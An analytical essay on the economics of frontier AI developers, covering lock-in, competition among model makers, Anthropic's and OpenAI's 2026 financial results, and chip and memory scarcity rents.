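**Copyright** makes it illegal to sell copies of someone else's program without permission. Anyone can duplicate the files of Adobe's Photoshop in minutes, but a rival that wants to sell a photo editor has to write its own. Hosts can sell open-weight models without having paid to train them, but they can't legally do the same with Photoshop. Copyright doesn't stop a rival from writing a different program that does the same job, though, so copyright alone can't explain high margins.

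**Switching costs** protect Oracle's profits from its database. A company that keeps its orders and payroll there also has years of its own programs that rely on how the database works. To leave, it must convert the data, rewrite the programs and check that nothing is missing. If that costs $5 million and the company plans ten years ahead, Oracle can charge it up to $500,000 a year more than an equally good rival would, ignoring interest. Oracle (2026) reports that "substantially all" software support customers renew when their contracts expire, and Oracle's *Form 10-K* for 2017 has nearly the same sentence.

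**Network effects** make a product more useful to each customer as more people use it. Most people had Microsoft's Windows, so programmers wrote for it, and people kept buying it because most programs ran on it. A rival operating system with few programs was hard to sell even if it was better.

**Bundling** means selling several products for one price, as Microsoft does with Word, Excel and other programs in Microsoft 365. Suppose an accountant would pay $100 for Excel and $40 for Word, and a novelist would pay the reverse. If Microsoft sells the programs separately, its best price is $100 each, and it takes in $200. If it sells them only as a pair for $140, both people buy the pair and Microsoft takes in $280. A rival with a slightly better spreadsheet must then persuade people who already have Excel to pay for a second spreadsheet.

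**Charging different customers different prices** brings in money from people who wouldn't pay full price. MathWorks sells MATLAB, a program for engineering calculations, to students for a small fraction of what companies pay. This works only if rivals can't undercut the full price, so it adds to the profit of a seller that is already protected from competition in some other way.

### Unix lost to a free rival and Oracle did not

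In the 1990s Sun Microsystems, IBM and Hewlett-Packard sold expensive servers that ran their own versions of the Unix operating system. Linux is free, behaves much like Unix and runs on cheap Intel chips. Amazon and the online broker E\*Trade both moved away from Sun. E\*Trade began replacing its Sun servers with Linux machines in December 2000 and, according to Baseline, saved $13 million in operating costs in the first year.

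Unix servers brought in about half of all server revenue in 1999. *Servers Sales Swoon A Little From April Through June* (Prickett Morgan, 2013), using figures from the market researcher IDC, puts their share at 15 percent, or $1.8 billion, in the second quarter of 2013. The next quarter, Unix server revenue was $1.3 billion, down 31 percent from a year earlier, while Linux servers brought in $3.4 billion, according to *Server Revenues Continue to Decline in 3Q13* (Kerner, 2013). IDC described Unix servers as generally higher-margin than the machines replacing them. Oracle had bought Sun for $7.4 billion, and Oracle's co-founder Larry Ellison talked of earning software-like profits from hardware, but hardware revenue "fell and then fell again" (Fortune, 2016).

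Windows also helped displace Unix, however. Windows servers overtook Unix servers in revenue in 2005, according to Microsoft's announcement *Windows Server in 1st place in World Wide Server Market* (Sinkevicius, 2006). In mid-2013 they still took in twice as much as Linux servers. Microsoft charged for Windows, so a paid product did well alongside a free one. Much of the saving also came from cheaper chips, and all these figures are for whole servers, not just their operating systems.

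Free databases such as PostgreSQL and MySQL have done less damage. Redgate's *What are the top database platforms in 2026?* (2026) reports that Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and Google lead the market by revenue, and that open-source and newer cloud databases are gaining on them very slowly. Oracle took in $24.5 billion from software licenses and support in fiscal 2026, only 1 percent less than the year before, though that figure includes other software. The revenue rankings understate the free products because, according to *AWS, Microsoft, Oracle, and Google Cloud Lead the Database Market*, they count open-source databases only where somebody sells a commercial version.

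The rival was free in both cases, so price can't explain the different outcomes. E\*Trade could run its web applications on Linux without changing much else, whereas a company leaving Oracle has to move its records and rewrite its own programs. Switching AI models is more like E\*Trade's move to Linux, because customers can often do it by editing a line of code.

### Railroads, power, telecom and airlines

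Narayanan and Kapur think AI also resembles infrastructure, because developers spend heavily before they sell anything and then offer much the same product as their competitors. They studied six such industries and found that in four (railroads, electricity, telecom and aviation), the companies that built the capacity kept little of the value it created. American railroads earned an estimated 15 percent a year through 1860, counting indirect returns, but then capacity caught up with demand and many went bankrupt. In the late 1990s, telecom capacity grew 186,000-fold in seven years, prices crashed and about $2 trillion of market value disappeared.

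Today's margins in these industries are not all thin, as NYU Stern's figures for January 2026 show.

| US industry | Gross margin | Net margin |
|---|---|---|
| Software | 72% | 25% |
| Semiconductors | 59% | 30% |
| Railroads | 51% | 25% |
| Telecom services | 59% | 14% |
| Power | 44% | 13% |
| Airlines | 25% | 3% |
| All industries | 38% | 10% |

Railroads now have the same net margin as software. But the four railroads in the data are the survivors of many bankruptcies and mergers, and net margin doesn't measure how much capital a business uses. American wireless carriers, for example, keep 19 percent of revenue as operating profit after tax, but they bring in only 55 cents of revenue a year for each dollar invested. Their return on capital is therefore about 10 percent, a fifth of software's.

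Narayanan and Kapur acknowledge a different explanation from Mihir Kshirsagar, a former antitrust litigator and Narayanan's colleague at Princeton. He blames regulation, rather than the economics of infrastructure, for the failure of railroad, power and telecom companies to keep more of the gains. In *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns*, Kshirsagar writes that seven financial groups controlled two-thirds of the country's railroad mileage by the early 1900s, so little competition remained. But the law came to require fixed rates based on weight and distance, so if a railroad made an Iowa farm twice as profitable, the farmer kept the gain. State commissions later limited electricity prices in a similar way.

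Kshirsagar argues that regulation limited railroads and utilities, but that they also couldn't see which customers were gaining the most and lacked the skills to run farms and factories themselves. He thinks AI companies face none of these limits, because no regulator sets their rates, they can see from usage which applications are growing, and Microsoft and Google already sell their own applications. He therefore thinks the big cloud companies might keep far more of the value than railroads did.

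The results of deregulation support both sides. Congress freed most airline fares in 1978 and most railroad rates in 1980. Railroads, which often face one competitor or none on a given route, now earn high margins. Airlines compete on most routes and still earn very little. Regulation may well explain why railroads once earned so little, but it doesn't explain airlines' low profits today. AI developers are more like airlines in this respect, because a customer in Ohio can use a model running in Oregon, so no developer has a local market to itself.

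The two industries that escaped did so in different ways. In chip fabrication, the Taiwanese company TSMC nearly monopolized the most advanced chips. Narayanan and Kapur explain that cloud companies supplement computer rental, which seems like a commodity, with ready-made services that are hard to replace. They also charge customers for moving data out and sign them up to spending commitments. This weakens Amodei's comparison between AI and the cloud, which relied mainly on the small number of firms. If cloud margins come from lock-in, three or four AI developers without it can't expect to earn the same margins.

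### How much revenue is enough

Narayanan and Kapur estimate that AI needs $16 trillion to $32 trillion of revenue a year, assuming a net margin of 5 percent. At software's margin of 25 percent, AI would need $3.2 trillion to $6.4 trillion, which is close to what the world now spends on software and IT.

These figures are probably too high, because net profit is calculated after subtracting the yearly cost of data centers. A company that writes off its data centers over five years and reports no profit has still recovered what it paid for them. Suppose other costs take half of revenue and the net margin is 5 percent, which leaves 45 percent of revenue to pay for the data centers. Spread over five years, the data centers cost $800 billion to $1.6 trillion a year, so AI companies would need yearly revenue of $1.8 trillion to $3.6 trillion. That is still a lot of money, but it doesn't require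 them to take in a large share of the world's wages.

### Making AI products harder to leave

Narayanan and Kapur expect AI developers to escape price competition by selling products built on top of their models. OpenAI, which has long earned most of its revenue from ChatGPT, already relies on such products more than Anthropic, which in early 2026 still earned most of its revenue by selling direct access to its models. In *The AI Infrastructure Revenue Gap*, Kshirsagar and Chen (2025) list things that tie a business to one model, such as instructions written for it, tests tuned to its behavior and data prepared for training it further. They consider lasting lock-in the most likely outcome, but they assumed that models had nearly stopped improving, and models have improved a great deal since.

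Stored memory and company data come closest to giving AI developers the protection Oracle has. After a year with a sales team, an AI assistant has stored conversations, documents and instructions that a new one would lack. But much of this is text, and a customer that can export it can give it to another model. Businesses also keep most of their important records in older systems such as Salesforce and SAP. AI developers send engineers into customers' offices, which Activant Capital, an investment firm, takes as a sign that better models alone aren't enough to displace those systems. The companies that already hold the data may therefore gain more from lock-in than the AI developers do.

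An agent that takes part in daily work could be harder to remove. In June 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Tag, which it designed to work more like a colleague than a tool. Narayanan and Kapur warn that such an agent could absorb so much of a company's unwritten knowledge that the company effectively couldn't remove it. They expect businesses to resist adopting one for that reason. Employees may also lose the skill to work without the agent, or grow fond of it. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, users protested until the company brought it back.

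Some of this lock-in will benefit companies other than the AI developers. Salesforce builds Claude into its software, and Tunguz, an investor, describes such arrangements as take-it-or-leave-it for the buyer. The buyer is tied to Salesforce, which can still bargain with Anthropic. Bundling has a similar effect. Microsoft includes its Copilot assistant in Microsoft 365, so customers feel they are getting AI for free. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has an office suite of that size.

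Long contracts and prepaid credits keep customers only until they expire, and large buyers can insist on terms that let them leave. Asking for a bigger commitment can also drive business away, as it did when Anthropic lost most of Replit's spending.

Payment by result would let developers charge each customer according to what the work is worth, much as MathWorks charges companies more than students. Suppose an AI agent resolves a complaint for 10 cents of compute and saves the business $5. The developer might charge $2, but a rival with an equally good agent can offer to do it for $1, so payment by result raises profits only if something else keeps the customer from leaving. Results are also hard to measure. Narayanan and Kapur note that a fee per resolved complaint tempts the seller to close cases without solving them, and the customer to put several problems into one case.

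Software's other advantages carry over poorly to AI. OpenAI's store for customized versions of ChatGPT never produced a network effect like that of Windows. A software company can sell the same code for decades, whereas a model is out of date within a year or so. AI developers also have to pay for compute, an expense that has reduced Oracle's margins as its cloud business has grown. Oracle's accounts show that between fiscal 2024 and 2026, cloud services grew from 37 to 51 percent of its revenue, while the share of cloud and software revenue left after direct costs, not counting sales and marketing, fell from 80 to 71 percent.

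### Agents that do the migration

Switching software is expensive largely because people have to do the work, and AI agents may be able to do it for them. Suppose $4 million of the $5 million it costs to leave Oracle pays for programming and testing, and the rest for retraining, approvals and lost working time. If agents cut that $4 million by 90 percent, the total falls to $1.4 million. Oracle can then charge only $140,000 a year more than its rival, instead of $500,000.

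A new supplier's agent could also help a company switch AI products by rewriting its instructions, converting its stored memory and running alongside the old system until the results matched. AI developers would then be selling a tool that makes it easier for their own customers to leave. In programming there is hardly anything to migrate. The blogger thomaaaskirk observes in *Unit economics vs. the singularity* that users can change models by switching one option.

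But an agent can't cancel a contract, copy data that the old supplier refuses to release, or be held responsible if payroll fails. Agents should therefore reduce the technical obstacles to leaving a supplier much more than the legal and organizational ones. So far they have not caused a mass departure from Oracle's databases. Many customers who did move went to Oracle's own cloud, adding $5.4 billion to its annualized cloud revenue over three years.

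### Which customers have moved

*Contested Ground* (2025) finds that businesses are buying from several AI providers at once, probably because their experience with older software made them wary of lock-in. Nicolas reports that on OpenRouter, open models' share of paid tokens rose from 32 percent in January 2026 to 70 percent in October. Closed models still received 72 percent of the spending, and their average price rose from 4.3 to 6.2 times that of open models. Lock-in is unlikely to explain why the remaining customers paid this larger premium, because OpenRouter is designed to make switching easy.

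OpenAI and Anthropic received 86 percent of companies' AI spending, up from 67 percent a year earlier. The increase could be an early sign of lock-in, but customers such as Rippling moved most of their work from one of the two to the other within months, so neither can count on keeping a particular customer.

Most of this evidence comes from programmers, who can switch models more easily than almost anyone. A hospital or insurer that has given an agent a year of memory might behave more like an Oracle customer. But Claude Tag is only about six months old, so few companies have had reason to find out how hard it would be to leave.

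## A temporary lead and what it costs to keep

A customer that can leave within months will stay only while its supplier's model is better or cheaper than the alternatives. According to premise 5, competitors match each new model before its developer has earned much from it. Competitors do match new models, usually within a year, but it is less clear that they do so before the developer has recovered its costs.

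### Earning back a model before rivals match it

Suppose a developer spends $10 billion on a model that does some kinds of work better than any other. Customers pay $5 a task above the running cost and buy 500 million tasks a month, so the developer takes in $2.5 billion a month toward its $10 billion. In general,

*months to break even = cost of the model ÷ (premium per task × tasks per month)*

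In this example, the developer needs a four-month lead to break even. It makes $5 billion if a rival takes six months to produce an equally good model and loses $2.5 billion if the rival takes three, assuming both then cut their prices to running cost. A lead of a given length is worth more as the market grows, because the developer earns its premium on more tasks.

A developer can survive on short leads as long as each one pays for the next, but its yearly accounts may show losses in the meantime. Suppose a model that cost $10 billion brings in $15 billion in a year when the developer spends $20 billion on a successor. The accounts for that year show a $5 billion loss, even though the first model brought in 50 percent more than it cost. The loss is harmless if the successor brings in more than $20 billion, but nobody knows yet whether it will.

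*Post-Noise Notes on the Anthropic S-1* (Kedrosky, 2026) reports that more than 80 percent of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue came from models released in the preceding six months. About 80 percent of its revenue in the first half of the year came from customers who pay by usage and can therefore cut back at any time. Kedrosky calls this a "rapid race against churn".

But customers who drop an old Claude model often move to a new one. In *SemiAnalysis解读Anthropic招股书*, a Chinese summary of a discussion among SemiAnalysis's analysts, 许 reports that existing customers were spending about nine times as much as a year earlier. A developer can therefore keep its customers even when its models go out of date quickly.

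Anthropic's third quarter suggests that growth slows when a lead slips. Its revenue growth fell from 144 percent in the second quarter to 47 percent. Mowshowitz writes that users disliked several versions of Claude Opus and found OpenAI's new Astra model impressive. OpenAI's revenue grew by nearly 50 percent in the same quarter, a rebound that The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* attributes partly to demand for the company's newer models. One quarter is weak evidence, and some observers think AI use dips in summer. Anthropic also still added $5.4 billion of quarterly revenue, so a weaker lead slowed its growth but did not reverse it.

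### Why following costs less than leading

Korinek and Vipra (2025) warn that economies of scale could push AI toward natural monopoly, a market that one firm can supply more cheaply than several. In *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) reply that although the best model is enormously expensive to train, an equally good one can be trained cheaply six months later.

A follower can nearly match the leader for much less money, for two reasons. Training follows a power law, so each further improvement takes a multiple of the compute, and developers keep finding ways to train with less. In a hypothetical example, halving a model's error rate takes ten times the compute, and the leader spends $10 billion to reach 5 percent. A follower that accepts 6 percent needs only about $5.5 billion. If it also waits six months while better methods cut training costs threefold a year,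 it needs about $3.2 billion.

Goldstein and Salib expect followers to keep imitating leaders cheaply indefinitely, and they describe a future in which AI companies have huge revenues and very thin margins. But cheap imitation only limits how long a lead lasts. In the example of the $10 billion model, six months was long enough to make $5 billion. Goldstein and Salib also argue that a little market power may be useful, because firms invest in new products partly to earn money before others copy them.

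### Why only a few developers can profit at once

In the entry example that ended with seven developers and a 70 percent gross margin, a larger market would have had room for more developers. But *Natural Oligopolies* (Shaked and Sutton, 1983) proved that some markets have room for only a few profitable firms, however large they are and however low the fixed cost. This happens when customers agree on which product is best and a better product costs little more to make, usually because the improvement comes from research.

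Suppose three models each cost $3 a task to run and get 5, 10 and 15 percent of tasks wrong. Customers lose between $300 and $900 per mistake, spread evenly across that range, and each buys from one of the three. If each developer sets the price that earns it the most given the others' prices, the best model sells for $28 a task and the second-best for $8. Customers who lose more than $400 per mistake choose the best model, which gives it five-sixths of the market. The third model sells nothing even at $3, because it is $5 cheaper than the second but its extra mistakes would cost every customer at least $15 a task on average.

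In a market of 6 billion tasks a year, the best model brings in $125 billion above running costs and the second-best $5 billion. Doubling the market would double both amounts and still leave the third developer with nothing. *Product Differentiation and Industrial Structure* (Shaked and Sutton, 1987) concludes that an industry like this stays concentrated no matter how large the economy becomes.

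But concentration does not guarantee profit. If the second developer cut its error rate from 10 to 7.5 percent, the best model's price would fall from $28 to $15.50. If it matched the leader's 5 percent, both would have to sell at $3, as in Bertrand's price war. The second developer is better off trailing the leader than matching it, so it has reason to spend on research only if it expects to overtake the leader or to stop others from overtaking it.

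AI fits the theory only partly. The best models often cost more to run, and a mistake in a meeting summary does far less harm than one in a contract, so some customers sensibly choose a weaker model, which leaves room for more developers. But *Natural Oligopoly with an Unlimited Number of Firms* finds that even when customers differ enough for the number of firms to grow with the market, the largest firm's share settles at 58 percent in a simple economic model, and the four largest together have 99 percent. The theory therefore gives a good reason to expect a few leading developers, but it doesn't imply that the same one will keep the lead.

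### Selling the first copies

In Shaked and Sutton's model, firms profit because their products differ. *Perfectly Competitive Innovation* (Boldrin and Levine, 2002) shows that an innovator can earn money even if everyone may copy the product and sell the copies, as long as the innovator owns the first copy and copying takes some time.

Suppose that each copy of a new program can be turned into ten in a month, at no other cost. A copy today is then worth ten times as much as a copy next month, because its owner could have ten by then. If the first copy sells for $1 billion, a copy is worth $100 million after one month and $1,000 after six, ignoring interest. The innovator comes out ahead if inventing the program cost less than $1 billion, although almost everyone who uses it later gets it for next to nothing. In Boldrin and Levine's notation, the innovation happens if

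*C ≤ q₀*

where *C* is the cost of creating the first copy and *q₀* is the price it sells for.

Faster copying does not necessarily lower the price of a product's first copy. If buyers want many more copies when later copies get cheaper, the first copy becomes more valuable, because its owner can soon supply them all. Otherwise, the first copy's price falls, but not to zero, because somebody will pay to have the product early. Film studios earn much of their money this way during a film's first weeks in theaters.

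A developer of a closed AI model is better protected than Boldrin and Levine's innovator. Its customers pay for the model's work but never receive a copy of the model, so a rival has to train its own, which takes months. A developer that publishes its model gives the first copy away and loses the income it could have earned from it.

Part of Boldrin and Levine's model is less encouraging for investors. Innovators compete for whatever they need to innovate, so the gains go to people who own something scarce. Their example is programmers who were good at writing operating systems when personal computers arrived. In AI, the equivalent would be leading researchers and chip owners. Boldrin and Levine also concede that the first copy may sell for less than it cost to produce, even when the innovation is worth making. If frontier models become expensive enough, the profits from a short lead will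 not cover their cost.

### How much innovators usually keep

In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy*, the economist William Nordhaus (2004) estimated that innovators captured about 2.2 percent of the value their innovations created in the United States between 1948 and 2001. Nearly all the rest went to consumers as lower prices. At that rate, in the earlier example of a $60 task that a model can do for $3, the developer would keep about $1.25 of the $57 gain.

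This is an average over most of the economy, and some companies did far better, including the software makers that earn 50 percent on their capital. If AI created $10 trillion of value a year, even 2.2 percent would be $220 billion, more than any company now earns. But all the innovators behind AI, including chip designers, would share that sum, and it would have to justify several valuations of around a trillion dollars.

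### Anthropic's accounts

Anthropic's October share-sale filing gave outsiders their first detailed look at what a lead earns and costs. The company made an operating profit of $974 million on revenue of $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, better than it had told investors to expect. Nolan reports that in the third quarter revenue rose to $17.0 billion but the company had an operating loss of $567 million.

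Anthropic's much larger net loss is a poor measure of how its business is performing. Strauss and O'Reilly (2026), in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO*, explain that $94.3 billion of the $104.0 billion net loss for the first nine months came mainly from notes that will turn into shares. As Anthropic's valuation rose, the shares it owed the noteholders became worth more, and accounting rules require it to record that increase as a loss although no cash leaves the company.

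Anthropic's third-quarter operating loss came from two expenses. One was a $2 billion charge for matching employees' charitable donations with company shares. Without it, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. The other was $5 billion of compute bought on short-term contracts, at prices well above its long-term rates. Anthropic usually contracts for compute 12 to 18 months ahead, so when demand grows faster than planned, it has to buy the rest at short notice. If the short-term compute cost 50 percent more than long-term compute would have, the premium was about $1.7 billion. Unexpectedly high demand can therefore make a model less profitable than expected.

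Price cuts also took about $600 million off revenue, but compute costs hurt profits much more. Strauss and O'Reilly calculate that compute costs rose 77 percent from the second quarter to the third, while revenue rose 47 percent. From the first quarter to the second, compute costs had risen 64 percent and revenue 144 percent. They compare Anthropic to an airline that has leased its planes in advance and must fill the seats.

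By November Anthropic had committed to spending about $895 billion, mostly on compute and infrastructure. That is 13 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic's customers, by contrast, can leave at any time. If a rival took the lead for a year and Anthropic's revenue stopped growing, it would still have to pay for the new capacity.

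Jeremie Eliahou Ontiveros of SemiAnalysis finds the commitments manageable. In the discussion that 许 summarizes, he compared commitments of about $500 billion with annualized revenue of $80 billion, and recalled that OpenAI once had $1.4 trillion of commitments and only $20 billion of revenue. Some of the contracts are also flexible. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* (2026) reports that Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for capacity through May 2029, but that either side can cancel with 90 days' notice. But the amended filing's total is well above Ontiveros's figure, and Kedrosky notes that most of the compute commitments cannot be cancelled.

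### What an 85 percent margin leaves out

SemiAnalysis's analysts put Anthropic's margin on inference at 85 percent and its margin after all compute at 41 percent. The two calculations are

*inference margin = (revenue − compute used to serve customers) ÷ revenue*

*compute margin = (revenue − all compute) ÷ revenue*

Of every $100 that customers pay Anthropic, $15 goes to compute for their requests. Almost three times as much, $44, goes to other compute, mainly for research and training, which leaves $41 for everything else.

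The split between the two kinds of compute is partly a matter of judgment, because the same chips can do either. If $5 of the $44 were really the cost of spare chips that Anthropic keeps for busy periods, the inference margin would be 80 percent. Outsiders can't check the split. Strauss and O'Reilly complain that Anthropic does not report how many tokens it sells, what a token costs it, or how much of its contracted capacity is in use.

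Palazzolo, in *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*, treats the 85 percent margin as a rebuttal to people who doubt the business. A margin that high does show that competition has not yet pushed prices down to running cost. But it leaves out research, and a developer that stopped doing research would lose its lead and then its margin. If leads are short, research is therefore a recurring cost of sales, like inference, except that it supports next year's sales rather than today's.

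The 41 percent accounts for research compute but not for salaries, sales costs or payments to the cloud companies that resell Claude. After those, Anthropic's operating profit in the second quarter was about 8 percent of revenue. The company's preferred profit measure, which also excludes pay in shares and the charitable charges, was 19 percent in the second quarter and 15 percent in the third. Pay in shares is still a cost to investors, because it gives employees part of the company.

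Whether Anthropic earns an economic profit depends on which investors' money one counts. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it, so it had used up only about $10 billion. A 10 percent return on that is $1 billion a year, which the company could soon be earning. But for investors who buy shares at a $1 trillion valuation to get the same return, the company would have to generate $100 billion a year in profits or increased market value.

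SemiAnalysis's analysts are optimistic because they expect margins to improve with size. Joey Brookhart, one of them, said that each additional dollar of Anthropic's revenue brought in about 90 cents of gross profit and 40 cents of operating profit, on par with the best cloud companies. Six days later, Anthropic's third-quarter results showed that revenue had risen by $5.4 billion and operating expenses by $6.9 billion. Even without the charitable charge, expenses rose by about 90 cents for each additional dollar of revenue. The 40-cent operating profit may return as cheaper long-term compute becomes available, but Anthropic has not yet earned it consistently.

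Future profits will also be harder to compare with these. Anthropic used to rent most of its compute as a service and record the cost as the capacity became available. It is now leasing equipment directly, including $161 billion of five-year leases with Broadcom, or about $32 billion a year. Accounting rules treat such leases more like equipment purchases.

### OpenAI's accounts

OpenAI's losses are much larger. Cape Fear Advisors cites OpenAI's 2025 accounts, which the journalist Ed Zitron obtained and the *Financial Times* verified. OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, an operating loss of about $1.60 per dollar of revenue. Almost half of the $34 billion went to Microsoft, its main supplier of compute and one of its investors.

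The ratio has since improved, but the losses have not. 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), citing the *Wall Street Journal*, puts OpenAI's third-quarter revenue at $10 billion and its adjusted operating loss at $10.9 billion. The loss excludes $2.6 billion in stock-based pay.

| 2026 | Revenue | Adjusted operating result | Adjusted margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, second quarter | $11.6 billion | about +$2.2 billion | 19% |
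| Anthropic, third quarter | $17.0 billion | about +$2.6 billion | 15% |
| OpenAI, second quarter | about $6.7 billion | −$10.1 billion | −150% |
| OpenAI, third quarter | $10.0 billion | −$10.9 billion | −109% |

The contrast resembles the Shaked and Sutton example, in which the best model earned 25 times as much as the second-best. Doug O'Laughlin, SemiAnalysis's president, similarly compared it to chipmaking, where the second-place company usually has a smaller share and a worse margin. He expects OpenAI to remain stuck in a price war.

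But much of the gap may have other causes. OpenAI offers ChatGPT to a vast number of people for free, and its accounts combine that expense with research on models it has yet to sell. Business customers now bring in more than half of its revenue. Sales to them doubled in a single quarter, which a company that is permanently behind would struggle to achieve. OpenAI has also begun selling advertising. *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) reports that these sales were on track to bring in $1 billion a year by August.

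Together, the two companies lost about $8.3 billion on $27 billion of revenue in the third quarter, by their own adjusted measures. Premise 5 is too strong for Anthropic, which has come close to paying for its next models with revenue from its current ones. It is more accurate for the two companies combined, because investors still fund a large part of what they spend to compete.

### When AI systems do the research

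All of this assumes that human researchers determine how fast AI improves. Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, could make leads either worthless or permanent.

The case for convergence, outlined earlier, is that developers with similar chips and data will end up with equivalent software. A model that can redesign its own software will keep finding improvements until few remain, and rival models will find equally good ones.

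The opposite view is that a small lead compounds. A developer with a slightly better AI researcher makes its next model sooner, and that model is an even better researcher. By the time a rival reaches the point where the leader started, the leader may be far ahead.

A simple calculation helps to separate the two. Suppose both developers improve at the same rate along the same path, with the follower always three months behind. The leader's advantage is

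*(1 + g)^L*

where *g* is the improvement per month and *L* is the lag in months. If models improve by 2 percent a month, the leader's model is 6 percent better. If self-improvement raises that to 30 percent a month, it is 2.2 times as good. The lag is still three months, but three months are now worth much more. If progress later slows to 2 percent because few improvements remain, the advantage shrinks back to 6 percent.

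A lead can become very valuable for a while even if the follower's lag doesn't grow. For the lag to grow, the leader must have something the follower lacks. It might keep its best model for its own research, so that nobody else can use or distill it. If the two started level, and the leader's research then advanced by 30 percent a month and the follower's by 20 percent, the leader would have a 2.6-fold advantage after a year. Or the leader might use the profits from its lead to buy more compute than anyone else.

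Followers will catch up with the leader only if improvements eventually run out, they can afford comparable compute, and they survive long enough. If, while improvement is fast, the leader earns enough to buy up the available chips, followers may lose equal access to hardware before their software catches up.

OpenAI lost almost $11 billion in a quarter and could still compete with Anthropic at the frontier because investors covered the loss. As long as investors are willing to do that, a leader cannot outspend its rivals simply by being more profitable, so profits alone are unlikely to make its lead permanent. Keeping the best model private is a more plausible way to make a lead last, but the developer gives up the revenue from selling that model while its rivals go on selling theirs.

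Customers pay little extra for a better model once it and its rival are both nearly perfect at a job. Even a growing lead would therefore make a developer rich only if customers had harder problems for the better model to solve, or if the developer found such problems itself.

Anthropic has told investors that it intends to automate its research. According to Mowshowitz, "closing the loop" of self-improvement is the core of the business plan in its filing, and the company claims that it will lose to its rivals if it fails. The plan shows how seriously Anthropic takes the possibility, but not whether automating research would give it a lasting advantage. The first developer to close the loop could win the market if leads compound. But if models converge, every developer will have to pay for automated research just to stay level, and customers will get most of the benefit.

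## Chips, memory and energy

A developer with the best model still needs machines to run it. According to premise 4, suppliers will build enough machines to meet demand, so compute will not be scarce for long. In late 2026 compute was scarce, and the companies that supply it earned far more than AI developers. Nvidia, which designs most AI chips, reported an operating profit of $77.5 billion for the quarter ending in October, more than four times Anthropic's third-quarter revenue.

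### Scarcity rent

A copied model still needs a machine to run on. When customers want more machine time than is available, the machines' owners can charge more than the machines cost. Economists call the excess *scarcity rent*.

In the market used earlier to compare Bertrand and Cournot, the price of a task is *60 − Q* dollars, where *Q* is the number of tasks in billions. With plenty of chips, competing developers push the price down to the $3 that each task costs in compute. If there are only enough chips for 20 billion tasks, customers bid against each other until the price reaches $40, at which they want exactly 20 billion.

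A developer that could still rent compute for $3 a task would make $37 on each one. But other developers with equally good models would offer the chip owner $4, then $5, and the bidding would continue until compute for one task cost $40. Developers would again earn nothing above running cost, and the $37 would go to the chip owner.

| Tasks the chips can do | Price of a task | Rent per task | Total rent |
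|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | $50.00 | $47.00 | $470 billion |
| 20 billion | $40.00 | $37.00 | $740 billion |
| 28.5 billion | $31.50 | $28.50 | $812 billion |
| 40 billion | $20.00 | $17.00 | $680 billion |
| 57 billion | $3.00 | $0.00 | $0 |

A developer with a better model can keep some of the money. If customers will pay $5 more per task for its work, it can charge $45 for a task that uses compute rivals value at $40, and keep the $5 difference. A shortage therefore hurts developers most when their models are close substitutes, as premise 2 assumes.

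The chip owner may not keep the rent either. A machine needs a processor, memory, a building and electricity to run, so if only memory is scarce, memory makers can raise their prices until they collect most of the $37.

### Monopoly rent

*Monopoly rent* comes from having few suppliers. A company that owned every chip would serve 28.5 billion tasks to maximize its total rent, even if it could easily build more chips. New factories end a shortage, but monopoly rent lasts until a competitor arrives with a good enough product.

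Premise 4 can therefore be true while a supplier still collects a large share of what customers pay. Suppose $2 of the $3 running cost is for Nvidia's chips. Nvidia's gross margin is about 75 percent, so about $1.50 of the $2 is gross profit. Competition among developers can push the price of the task down to $3, but a much lower price would require competition among chip designers.

The two kinds of rent are hard to separate in a company's accounts, but the change in its margin during a shortage gives some indication of which kind it earns. A company that depends on scarcity earns a high margin only when supply is short, while one with few rivals can also earn it in ordinary times. The table shows the latest quarterly results, with TSMC's margin from 박 (2026), *TSMC, 3분기 순이익 68.7% 증가…6분기 연속 사상 최대*, and SK Hynix's from Nam (2026), *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil*.

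| Company | What it sells | Revenue | Operating profit | Operating margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | AI chips and systems | $115.8 billion | $77.5 billion | 67% |
| TSMC | Chip manufacturing | $46.7 billion | about $27 billion | 59% |
| SK Hynix | Memory | about $79 billion | $62.8 billion | 80% |
| Anthropic | Access to models | $17.0 billion | −$0.6 billion | −3% |

### Nvidia and TSMC

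Nvidia's revenue doubled in a year, but its operating margin rose only from 63 to 67 percent. That suggests its profit comes mainly from having few good rivals. But demand for its chips was already strong a year earlier, so the shortage may have raised both margins. Nvidia's margin will probably outlast the shortage. The main threat to it is other chip designs, including its customers' own.

Nvidia owns no chip factories. TSMC makes its processors and those of most companies trying to replace it, so TSMC gets paid whichever company wins. TSMC's near-monopoly on the most advanced chips should outlast the shortage.

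张's *台积电法说会*, a Chinese report of TSMC's October call with investors, puts the company's capital spending for 2026 at a record $60 billion to $64 billion, with about 25 construction projects under way. A newly announced factory in Tainan will not start mass production until the first half of 2028. A second factory in Arizona, already built and now being equipped, should start in the third quarter of 2027. New supply of advanced processors therefore takes at least a year and a half to arrive after the decision to build.

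TSMC is building faster than a monopolist would if it wanted to keep chips scarce. Its chief executive, C.C. Wei, said the company had no intention of leaving business to others, which suggests that it would rather meet demand itself than let high prices attract a competitor. TSMC's gross margin slipped to 66.4 percent in the third quarter, and Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high* (2026) attributes the decline to larger shipments from its new 2-nanometer process.

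### Memory

The profits of memory makers look much more like scarcity rent. SK Hynix's revenue rose 328 percent in a year and its operating profit rose 632 percent. Those growth rates imply that its operating margin was about 47 percent a year earlier and that its expenses grew by only about 60 percent. Some of the extra revenue came from more advanced products, but most of it must have come from higher prices.

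SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make most of the world's memory, as they did in 2023, when a glut left SK Hynix with a large operating loss. The small number of suppliers didn't keep prices up then, so it can't be the whole reason for an 80 percent margin now.

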